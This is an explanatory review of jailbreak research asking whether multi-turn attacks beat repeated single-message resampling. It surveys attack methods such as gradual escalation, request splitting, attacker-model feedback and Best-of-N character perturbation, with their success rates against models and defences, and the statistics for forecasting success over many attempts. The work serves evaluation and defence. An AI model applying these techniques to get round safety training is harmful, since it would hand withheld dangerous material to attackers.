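# Does multi-turn jailbreak success exceed what repeated single-turn resampling would achieve?

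## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and why compare it with repeated attempts?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce material its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. A multi-turn jailbreak does this over several messages instead of one. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei et al., 2026) explains that the early messages often set up a harmless-looking context, and the attacker makes the real aim explicit only after the model has gone along with part of it. Researchers run such attacks to find weaknesses before anyone misuses them, and they usually report that conversations succeed more often than single messages. But a conversation also gives the attacker more tries. Someone who sends ten messages gets ten replies, and often one bad reply is enough to count as a success. Some of the reported advantage may therefore come from the extra tries.

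Every such test has three parties. The attacker writes the messages and may be a person, a fixed script or a second language model. The target is the model under attack. The judge, a person or a model, decides whether a reply fulfils the harmful request.

Suppose a bookshop has instructed its website's chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. A customer who wants the name can ask for it outright once. She can also ask ten times in the same words, opening a new chat each time so that none contains the earlier refusals. Or she can send ten messages in one chat, first asking for the list of suspects, then about their alibis, and finally whose alibi is false.

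A turn is one message and the reply to it. A target call is one reply from the target, whether or not it is a refusal. An attempt is one complete run of an attack on one request, however many turns it takes. The customer who asks in ten new chats makes ten attempts, while the customer who stays in one chat for ten turns makes one. Both use ten target calls. The ten-chat method is called resampling, which means making repeated, independent, single-message attempts.

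The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which the judge finds the attack succeeded. When an attacker gets N attempts at each request, researchers may report ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on how researchers use these rates, points out that repeating any jailbreak trivially raises its ASR when one success is enough and the target's replies vary.

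### Why asking again can work

Replies vary because chat models normally sample them. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely fragments. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely fragment, which engineers call greedy decoding. At ordinary settings the model can refuse a message in one chat and answer the same message in the next.

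*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often this happens. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Part of that variation comes from mixing temperatures, but five samples at temperature 1.0 alone still disagreed on 13% to 24% of requests. A change from refusal to partial answer counts as a disagreement, so these figures don't show how often a refusal became full compliance. Some of the variation is also noise. Even at temperature zero, labels differed on 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

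Repeating a request many times can greatly raise the chance of at least one success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, a hundred times each. A judge model applying a detailed rubric found at least one success for half of the requests, although the same requests had scored 0% in the main benchmark. Luck can also make an attack look more effective than it is when researchers test it only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes jailbreak prompts that pass a single check by chance but fail a stricter test that checks them repeatedly.

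### The attacks and the requests

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn attacks and found that one method often combines several tactics. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with an innocuous related topic and moves towards the real request in small steps. The best-known example is Crescendo (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*), which builds on the target's own replies. In splitting, the attacker breaks the request into questions that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Some attacks use a second language model, the attacker model, to read each reply, identify why the last message failed and revise the plan.

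Most of the studies take their harmful requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which contains 510 requests, 400 in text and 110 involving images, in categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built it to make attacks comparable, because earlier papers had each used their own requests and scoring. Researchers rarely run the whole set. Zhang and colleagues use a subset of 159 requests that is common in multi-turn work, and the human study below uses 240. HarmBench also assumes greedy decoding, for efficiency. Under that assumption, repeating a message produces the same reply, so a single-turn success rate measured this way leaves out any further successes an attacker could get by resampling.

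### Two gaps that made conversations look stronger

In an early and influential study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, who attack models professionally, to break four defences built on Meta's Llama-3-8B. In their summary, they report success rates above 70% against defences that automated single-turn attacks broke less than 10% of the time. The full results, on 240 HarmBench requests, are less uniform.

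| Defence | Human testers, multi-turn | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The headline claim holds for LAT and CYGNET, but not for RR, where the human testers' success rate was well below 70%, or for DERTA, which was already weak against automated attacks. The 0% success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, and Li, Han and colleagues advise against comparing them directly with the human figure.

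The human and automated attacks differed in much more than the number of turns. Up to three people worked on each request, each starting from scratch and working for up to 30 minutes. They could send as many messages as time allowed and choose among three temperatures. They read every reply and adjusted their tactics, and in a survey afterwards some described restarting a conversation or branching off from an earlier point when it went wrong. The automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. Several of them also made many attempts, searching through candidate messages, and two used the model's internal weights, which the humans could not see. Judging was stricter for the humans, whose successes needed more approvals than automated ones.

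Of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests, 91.6% took more than one turn. The testers chose to work this way, but we can't tell whether they needed the extra turns, because no comparable group was restricted to single messages. The paper leaves that experiment to later work, and it also warns against reading its results as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks. The last column of the table gives a small hint of what additional tries can do. Counting a success by any of six automated attacks, instead of only the best one, nearly doubles the success rate against DERTA. Against RR and LAT it adds only three or four points, which leaves most of the human advantage in place.

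*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison because the same automated attack produces both figures. It reports 86% success on Llama-3.1-8B with up to five turns, against 35% with one. An attacker model rewrites a harmful request from AdvBench, an older request set, and sends it to the target. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores the reply. If the attack has failed, the attacker model uses the reply to write a new message in the same conversation. The run ends at the first success or at the turn limit.

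Here human skill and working time can't explain the gain, but the five-turn version still differs from the one-turn version in three ways at once. It gets up to five target calls and five verdicts instead of one of each, every message after the first draws on the target's previous replies, and the target generates each reply with the earlier exchange in its context. Reddy and colleagues credit the gain to adaptation and to a gradual weakening of the target's safeguards over a long exchange, but they did not run the attack with five fresh rewrites in five new chats, so their figures can't be used to separate these effects from repetition. If every request had the same 35% chance of success on each of five independent tries, about 88% of requests would succeed at least once, slightly more than the 86% that AutoAdv achieved. Real requests differ in difficulty, and those that almost never succeed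 would pull the resampled figure down, perhaps by a lot. Still, the jump from 35% to 86% is not by itself evidence that a conversation works better than repeated single-turn attempts.

A second AutoAdv paper, from November 2025, makes the July gap look less stable. Reddy and colleagues report up to 95% success on the same target within six turns, which they call a 24% improvement over single-turn attacks. It is unclear whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain, but either way the single message now succeeded more than 70% of the time, at least twice the earlier rate. The requests now came from a mixture of AdvBench and HarmBench. The scoring formula had also changed, and a reply that does not refuse now counts as a jailbreak if it scores just one point above the minimum for detail or persuasiveness. The attacker's instructions for the opening message were now explicitly aimed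 at first-turn success. The size of a multi-turn advantage depends heavily on how effective the single message used for comparison is.

Comparing success rates across papers is even harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, does not directly compare published multi-turn success rates, because the studies use different requests, turn limits, target model versions, judges and stopping rules.

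### Three possible sources of the gap

Once the setup is the same on both sides, a multi-turn attack can still beat a single message in three ways.

A multi-turn jailbreak gives the attacker more tries. An unlikely reply is more likely to appear at least once in ten replies than in a single one. The bookshop's customer benefits from this even if she learns nothing between messages.

It can also use attacker feedback, meaning that the attacker chooses the next message based on the target's earlier replies. The customer may notice that the chatbot talks freely about alibis and ask more about them. This does not require a continuous conversation, because she could use what she has learned in a new chat, where the chatbot would have no record of the first.

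The remaining source is target context, the earlier turns that the target sees when it replies. After describing every suspect's alibi, the chatbot may treat a question about the false one as another question of the same kind. People usually mean this when they say that a conversation wears a model down. But context can also make the attacker's task harder. Some of the red teamers who worked with Li, Han and colleagues reported that LAT rarely stopped refusing once it had started, and that a single spoiled reply from RR forced them to restart or go back to an earlier point. They found DERTA easier to persuade. These impressions come from an optional survey, but they are a reason not to assume that every extra turn helps.

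### The resampling explanation

The resampling explanation is the hypothesis that multi-turn attacks succeed more often mainly because they get more tries, though feedback and context may also have some effect. If it is right, an attacker who uses the same number of target calls on independent single messages should succeed at roughly the same rate. The hypothesis is about what multi-turn jailbreaks should be compared with, not whether they work or are dangerous. Yang and colleagues made the case for it in a 2025 paper. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as arguing that repeated sampling may largely explain multi-turn jailbreaks, but disputes this view for its own attack.

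There are good reasons to take the resampling explanation seriously. It requires only the randomness that Larsen and Nguyen and colleagues observed, and neither the human study nor AutoAdv rules it out. Zhang and colleagues compared several multi-turn attacks under common limits and conclude that, for some of them, the attack success rate (ASR) partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

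Li, Wulianghai and colleagues take the opposing view, that a multi-turn attack differs in kind from a repeated request because the attacker spreads the harmful aim over many messages, so no single one has to reveal it. They also report evidence from controlled tests that success depends more on how deliberately an attack organises its aim across turns than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries. Resampling also has a limit that supports their view, since it can succeed only if the target has some chance of complying with the repeated message. If the target always refuses, the attacker has to change either the message or what comes before it. How often targets refuse that consistently has to be measured, as does the effect of which message is repeated, since a bare request and a well-disguised one may have very different chances of success.

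The answer affects how developers should test their models. If multi-turn jailbreaks succeed mostly because the attacker gets extra tries, developers can find many of the same weaknesses by sending single messages repeatedly, which is simpler than steering an attacker model through long conversations. In that case, a test that sends each message once will understate the risk. If the jailbreaks succeed because the target model sees the earlier turns, repeating single messages will not uncover the problem.

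Defences differ in the same way. To counter persistence, a developer has to lower the chance of a bad reply on each call or limit the number of calls; Li, Han and colleagues suggest exploring rate limits in future defences. A filter that checks one conversation at a time would offer little protection, because the attacker can open a new chat for every try. To counter attacker feedback, Novikova and colleagues propose that providers keep their own record of refused exchanges, so that an attacker cannot benefit from reading a refusal and then deleting it from the conversation. To counter the use of target context, a filter has to check the whole conversation, not just the latest message. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues therefore consider turn-by-turn safeguards structurally insufficient.

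## How far does repetition alone raise the success rate?

Suppose a target has a fixed probability p of giving a harmful reply each time an attacker sends it a certain message in a new chat. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the bookshop's chatbot reveals the murderer's name one time in ten, a customer who asks in ten new chats has a 65% chance of learning it, rising to 88% with twenty chats. This calculation is exact for a single repeated request, but it is wrong when researchers apply it to an average success rate over many requests.

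### Why the average misleads

ASR@1 is the average of p over all the requests in a test, and putting that average into the formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts when p varies between requests. For example, suppose half the requests in a set have p = 0.2 and the target always refuses the other half. In ten attempts per request, the attacker breaks 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of the first half and none of the second, so ASR@10 is 45%. ASR@1 is 10%, from which the formula gives 65% for ten attempts. With more attempts, the true figure cannot exceed 50%, while the formula's estimate approaches 100%.

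When requests differ in difficulty, applying the formula to the average success rate overestimates ASR@N, because only the first success on each request counts and many later successes fall on easy requests the attacker has already broken. The formula therefore gives the highest ASR@N that independent attempts could reach for a given ASR@1, and they reach it only if every request is equally hard. The lowest possible value is ASR@1 itself, which occurs if the target always complies with some requests and never with the others.

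AutoAdv's success rate rose from 35% with one turn to 86% with up to five. Five independent one-turn attempts could have broken anywhere from 35% to 88% of the requests, depending on how much the requests varied in difficulty. If many requests almost never succeeded and a fair number almost always did, the figure might be around 60%, and the conversation would have added about 26 points. A tester would have to record several one-turn attempts on each request to find the actual figure.

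### Estimating the rate from recorded attempts

Say a tester sends one request n = 10 times and the judge finds c = 2 successes. To estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts, she could set the per-attempt success rate p to 0.2, which gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. On average, this estimate is too low. A request with a small chance of success will often show none in ten attempts, and the formula then puts its chance of success at zero.

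Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, describe an unbiased alternative from research on code-writing models. The tester works out how often a random selection of k of her n recorded attempts would include at least one success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) of those selections contain only failures. For one request the estimate is

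1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

In the example, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimate is 78%. The tester repeats the calculation for every request and averages the results to get ASR@k. She has to fix n in advance and continue after a success, since stopping at the first one would distort the count. She also needs at least k recorded attempts per request, so a hundred attempts can't give ASR@1000 this way.

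### What happens over thousands of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how far the success rate climbs with repeated attempts. They sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to its characters each time. A judge model checked each reply, and people reviewed every reply it flagged. The attack is a form of resampling because the program chose each change at random and ignored earlier replies.

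With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. Sending each request once, unmodified, succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of the gain came in the first 100 attempts, which were enough to reach 50% against GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9, and 41% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

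Repeated sampling also broke two of the defences that human testers had broken in conversation. Hughes and colleagues reached 52% against a Llama model protected by RR, while the human testers in Li, Han and colleagues' study had reached 51.7%. Against CYGNET, they reached 67% after adjusting its system prompt, compared with 70.4% for the human testers. The two studies used different selections from HarmBench and judged success differently, so the close match is partly luck. Repeated sampling also needed up to 10,000 messages per request, far more than a person could type in the half hour each tester had. Still, the results show that these defences can be broken without a conversation, even though other automated attacks scored low against them.

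On the three models Hughes and colleagues highlight, sending 500 altered versions of a request succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as sending the unchanged text 500 times at temperature 1, which implies a success rate of roughly 3% to 19% for plain repetition. Repetition can work much better on smaller open models. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, sent plain HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B and got at least one harmful reply for 46% of them within 50 attempts and 65% within 1,000. Raising the temperature helped only up to about 1.0. Beyond that, the replies soon became incoherent and the success rate dropped sharply.

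### Why the gains slow down

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple empirical rule described most of their curves:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each target. When ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so under the rule this share shrinks as a power of N. Predictions of the final success rate from only the first 1,000 attempts had an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks, and were consistently too low for targets whose final rate was high.

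For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power of N. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the average across requests can still follow a power law. In the data from Hughes and colleagues, failures fell exponentially for each request, but the average fell more slowly because the attacker soon broke the easy requests and left those with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). This also explained why the success rate against Llama 3 8B had risen faster than any power law. The attacker broke every request on that model within the budget, so no group of nearly unbreakable requests slowed the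 average.

### The SABER model

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into SABER, a method for forecasting ASR@N from a small test. Kazdan and colleagues had already fitted the same kind of distribution to repeated attempts.

The model gives each request its own success probability p, which stays the same on every attempt. Across requests, these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with an average of α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the curve piles up near zero, which means many very hard requests. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the exact success rate:

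ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The fraction is easier to read as a product of N terms:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each term is the chance that a request that has failed on every attempt so far also fails on the next one. The terms get closer to 1 because the remaining requests are increasingly the hard ones.

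With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is about 9%. The table compares the model with the naive formula, which uses that average for every request. The last column applies the model to a request whose first N attempts all failed.

| Attempts (N) | ASR@N if all requests are equal | ASR@N with Beta(0.4, 4) | Chance that the next attempt succeeds after N failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.4% |
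| 10 | 61% | 41% | 2.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 0.04% |

The figures in the last column fall because the attacker has already succeeded on the easy requests and only harder ones remain. The requests themselves are unchanged, and the decline does not mean that the target has become more careful.

For large N, the exact expression comes close to a power law:

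ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The share of unbroken requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so the attacker progresses faster when α is larger. (One passage of the SABER paper states the opposite, contradicting the paper's own formula.) With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to about 40% of its previous value. Breaking 95% of requests would take about 6,600 attempts on each. The approximation is poor when N is small. In this example, it gives a success rate of 33% at N = 10, while the exact rate is 41%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small N.

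To use the model, a tester makes n attempts on each request and finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. The fit allows for the fact that a request with no success in 100 attempts may still have a small chance. In the version that usually worked best, the anchored estimator, she then starts from the success rate she has actually measured at n and uses the model only to project it forwards:

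ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If she measured 74% at 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the remaining 26% should shrink to between 10% and 11% at 1,000 attempts. The formula no longer contains β, so an error in estimating β doesn't directly affect this prediction.

### How well the forecasts hold up

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three single-message attacks, two targets and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts. Over the twelve combinations, the anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6 points at worst. Putting each request's observed success rate into the basic formula gave an average error of 12.04 points and never overestimated the true rate. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the twelve combinations, and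 the forecasts were still fairly accurate in the other three.

One of the three attacks, Jailbreak-R1, uses a model trained to rewrite harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distribution implies a success rate of about 20% for a single rewrite. The measured rate, according to HarmBench's judge model, was 84% with 20 independent rewrites and 93% with 50. The attacker held no conversation and did not use the target's replies. A multi-turn attack that makes 20 target calls on the same requests would therefore need to exceed 84%, not 20%, to show that the conversation helped.

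More attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions give single-attempt success rates of about 15% for the random character changes from Best-of-N and 27% for ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that an attacker adds to a request. The random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by N = 15, and at N = 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM had a smaller α (0.16, against 0.37), meaning it worked well on some requests and hardly at all on many others, where further attempts added little.

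Resampling can also change which model looks safer. Beyer and colleagues attacked several models with GCG, a method that uses a model's internal gradients to search for text to add to a request. With one reply per request, the attack success rate was 20% for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. The rate for a Llama 3 model with the circuit-breaker defence rose only from 2% to 11%. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist a persistent attacker.

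### Where the model fails

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so under SABER the success rate must approach 100% as attempts increase. A real target may refuse some requests every time, perhaps because a filter blocks them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of requests has no chance of success (p = 0), and ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π. Tests can't easily distinguish a p of zero from a tiny one, since even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a p of about 0.03%. If a ten-turn conversation succeeded on many requests that had failed in thousands of single-message attempts, more attempts with the same messages would not explain the result well, but a better single message still might.

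Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve at very large N. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that failures fall as a power of N when the attack is weak or absent, but can fall exponentially under a strong one. They attribute this to a strong attack giving even the safest requests some minimum chance of success. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential decline may come from the size of the test set. Once an attacker has broken nearly everything in a set of 400 requests, the curve depends on the hardest one, and failures on a single request always fall exponentially.

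Biroli also challenges the power law itself. In experiments on small open models, mostly with random noise added to the target's internal representation of the request, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. On two Qwen models, Biroli fitted a different distribution to the first 100 altered versions of each request and used it to predict the results for up to 10,000. These predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta model. On the smaller Qwen model, both methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with a conversation of five or ten turns.

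Judge errors matter much sooner. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 200, and its mistakes are independent, it will report a success on 39% of requests after 100 attempts even if the target never complies. In Biroli's human check, only 14% of the replies flagged by one judge model were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench's judge. The forecasts worked with either judge, but they predict the judge's verdicts, which may not reflect harm. A multi-turn attack that scores every reply also risks accumulating false positives.

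The basic formula also requires independent attempts. Suppose that, for one request, half of all random alterations give a 20% chance of success and the other half give none. An attacker who makes a new alteration for each attempt has a 10% chance every time, and a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. An attacker who makes one alteration and collects ten replies to it uses the same number of target calls but succeeds only 45% of the time, because a bad alteration makes all ten attempts fail. The earlier example used the same numbers, but here the 10% average is the right figure for the first attacker. Biroli models this difference and finds that extra replies to one alteration are at first about as useful as new alterations, then bring diminishing returns.

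Repeating a fixed message at temperature 0 should gain nothing, because the target should give the same reply every time, making p either 0 or 1. Real systems are not perfectly repeatable, so a small gain is possible. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no improvement when they sent unchanged text requests 500 times at this setting. An attacker who varies the message or continues a conversation still gets new replies, so repeating a fixed message at temperature 0 would be a weak baseline for a multi-turn attack, even with an equal number of target calls.

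When an attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next message, p changes from one message to the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such adaptive attacks from their method. The formulas can still apply to whole conversations if each one starts afresh and the attacker carries nothing over from the last. In that case, p is the chance that a whole conversation succeeds, and N is the number of conversations.

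## What counts as one attempt, and when is success scored?

In a single-turn test, one attempt is one message, one reply and one verdict. A conversation has no such natural unit, so the number of chances the attacker appears to get depends on what the tester records.

Suppose an attacker model, instead of a customer, tries to get the murderer's name out of the bookshop's chatbot. It drafts a plan and opens a chat. The chatbot answers the first message but refuses the second, so the attacker model abandons the chat, drafts a new plan and starts again. In the second chat, the chatbot gives the name on the fifth turn, after refusing the first message sent at each of turns three, four and five. After each of these refusals, the attacker model makes a retry, which means it deletes the failed exchange and sends a different message in its place, so the chatbot no longer sees that it refused.

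We assume that every message is 50 tokens long and every reply is 250, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

| What the tester counts | Total | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | The whole run, including the restart |
| Conversations | 2 | One abandoned, one finished |
| Turns in the finished conversation | 5 | The three deleted exchanges no longer appear |
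| Target calls | 10 | 2 in the abandoned chat, 5 kept, 3 deleted |
| Attacker-model calls | 12 | 10 messages and 2 plans |
| Tokens the target processes | 9,000 | Each call includes the whole chat so far |

The finished transcript shows one attempt of five turns, but the chatbot generated ten replies, and any of them could have given the name away. Comparing this run with one single message gives the conversation ten chances against one, and comparing it with five single messages, one for each visible turn, still gives it twice as many chances. To match the number of calls to the target, the tester would send ten single messages.

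Even then, the two sides would use different numbers of tokens, because the chatbot reads the earlier conversation before each reply. The fifth turn therefore takes five times as many tokens as the first. Ten separate messages of the same length would take 3,000 tokens, a third of what the conversation used, though software that stores its earlier work can avoid part of the difference.

Real studies also leave deleted turns out of their counts. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the average length of several multi-turn attacks, counting only the turns left in the final conversation. They warn that the 2.7-turn average for Chain-of-Attacks is much lower than the number of turns actually used, because the attack deletes turns as it runs.

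### How multi-turn studies count effort

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *TRACE* when they tested a defence that makes the target reason about the whole conversation before it replies. They ran seven multi-turn attacks, each under the rules of its original paper, and measured the attacker's effort in a unit suited to each attack.

| Attack | Unit of effort | Limit for each request | After a success |
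|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Turns | 3 conversations of up to 7 turns | Runs the other conversations anyway |
| Crescendo | Turns | 3 conversations of up to 10 turns | Runs the other conversations anyway |
| ActorAttack | Attempts | 3 conversations, each with 5 turns and up to 2 closing ones | Stops |
| FITD | Attempts | 3 conversations of up to 35 queries | Stops |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Iterations | 3 parallel searches of up to 10 iterations | Stops |
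| AMA | Iterations | 3 searches of up to 3 iterations | Stops |
| ICON | Reformulations | 6 | Stops |

An FITD attempt nominally has eight turns, but refusals and rewording can raise that to 35 queries, so three attempts can use 105. Three ActorAttack attempts use about 21 turns if the target rejects nothing. One Chain-of-Attacks iteration can contain up to five rounds of conversation. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are not always directly comparable across attacks with such different limits.

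They solve this by dividing the average effort per request by the ASR, which gives the effort per successful jailbreak, and then dividing the defended model's figure by the undefended model's. The unit cancels out, so the result is how many times more effort a successful attack takes with the defence in place. For ActorAttack, it took 11.9 times as much. Most of that increase comes from the success rate, which fell from 45.0% to 4.2%, a factor of 10.7. The attacker made only about 11% more attempts per request, and the limit of three attempts would have kept that number from rising much anyway. This ratio is useful for comparing defences against the same attack, but it can't show whether Crescendo needs fewer replies than FITD, or whether either beats repeated single messages.

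### Target calls as the common budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes target calls as the common unit and gives three reasons. Every attack that works from outside the model has to query the target, while only some use other resources, such as an attacker model or an extra judge. A real attacker is also likely to run short of target calls, since providers limit requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful ones. Finally, anyone can count calls, even to a commercial model whose size and computing requirements are secret.

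He and colleagues count each reply that the target model independently generates as one call, including refusals, blocked replies and any replies generated during the attack's warm-up. A batch of ten replies therefore counts as ten calls. They count calls to the attacker model and to auxiliary judges separately. The run on each request ends at the first reply that the judge marks as a success, or when the budget of B calls runs out. The score, ASR@B, is the share of requests with a success within B target calls, so B here is a number of replies, not whole attempts. They report the score as a curve over every budget from 1 to B.

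They applied these rules to 11 published attacks on five targets: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The table shows the results on 200 HarmBench requests with up to 100 calls each. Template attacks have only a few fixed messages. They tried each message once because they ran the targets at temperature 0, where repeating a message should produce the same response.

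| Attack | Where its messages come from | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, average of five targets | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 8 templates | 56.5% | 24.1% | – |
| CipherChat | 5 templates | 84.5% | 88.5% | – |
| CodeAttack | 8 templates | 95.5% | 90.7% | – |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 96.0% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| AutoDAN | Attacker model | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| GPTFuzzer | Attacker model | 78.5% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
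| PAIR | Attacker model | 79.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 92.0% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| TAP | Attacker model | 91.5% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Attacker model | 96.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| ReNeLLM | Attacker model | 99.0% | 98.7% | 3.9 |

Best-of-N, which does not adapt to the replies, did better on average than six of the seven attacks that use an attacker model. Two of the three template attacks, CipherChat and CodeAttack, did better than Best-of-N. Much of the published success of an attack that looks sophisticated may therefore come from a generous budget.

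Which attack succeeds more often can also depend on the call budget. TAP uses an attacker model to grow a tree of candidate messages, scores the target's replies and drops the weaker branches. Against Llama 3.1 8B with five calls per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%. On a second set of 100 requests, TAP had the higher average success rate across all five targets at up to ten calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N had the higher rate at 50 and 100. PAIR uses an attacker model to keep rewriting one message in response to the target's last reply. Its success rate ranked last of eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100.

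The lead at five calls on Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing than the reversal at 100 calls, because it amounts to 34 of the 200 requests rather than nine. He et al. estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the set of requests, and they advise against reading much into small differences at a single budget. Their estimate does not include variation between repeated runs of the attacks or disagreement between judges.

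An attack that makes few calls to the target may still need many calls to its attacker model. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM passed a 60% success rate with one target call per request, but it needed an average of 17.5 attacker calls to prepare that message. PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls to pass 60%, but only about seven attacker calls. No attack needed the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success.

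The comparison does not cover multi-turn attacks, which He and colleagues leave to future work. TAP and PAIR use the target's replies, but they send each new message without the earlier exchange. The results show that a shared budget can change the ranking of single-message attacks, including some that use attacker feedback. They do not show whether keeping the earlier conversation in the target's context helps an attack succeed.

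### The case for counting computation

A target call can be cheap or expensive, and Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to treating all of them alike. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step. Running a model once takes roughly

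2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, where the parameters are the numbers a model learned in training. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up this cost for the target, the attacker model and the judge, plus the cost of any gradient calculations, and plot the success rate against the running total.

Attacks with identical success rates can require very different amounts of computation. On the base version of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model without the later stages of training, three attacks all succeeded on every HarmBench request within ten steps. To succeed on half of the requests, a template attack needed an average of 9.2 trillion operations per request, PAIR 11.2 trillion, and the gradient-based attack GCG 59.3 trillion. In each step, GCG runs 128 candidate texts through the target to find the most promising one but generates only one reply, so counting replies would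 miss nearly all of that computation.

Measuring computation would also account for the growing length of a conversation. In the bookshop example, the ten calls in the multi-turn run used three times as many tokens as ten single messages, so by the formula above they would take about three times as much computation.

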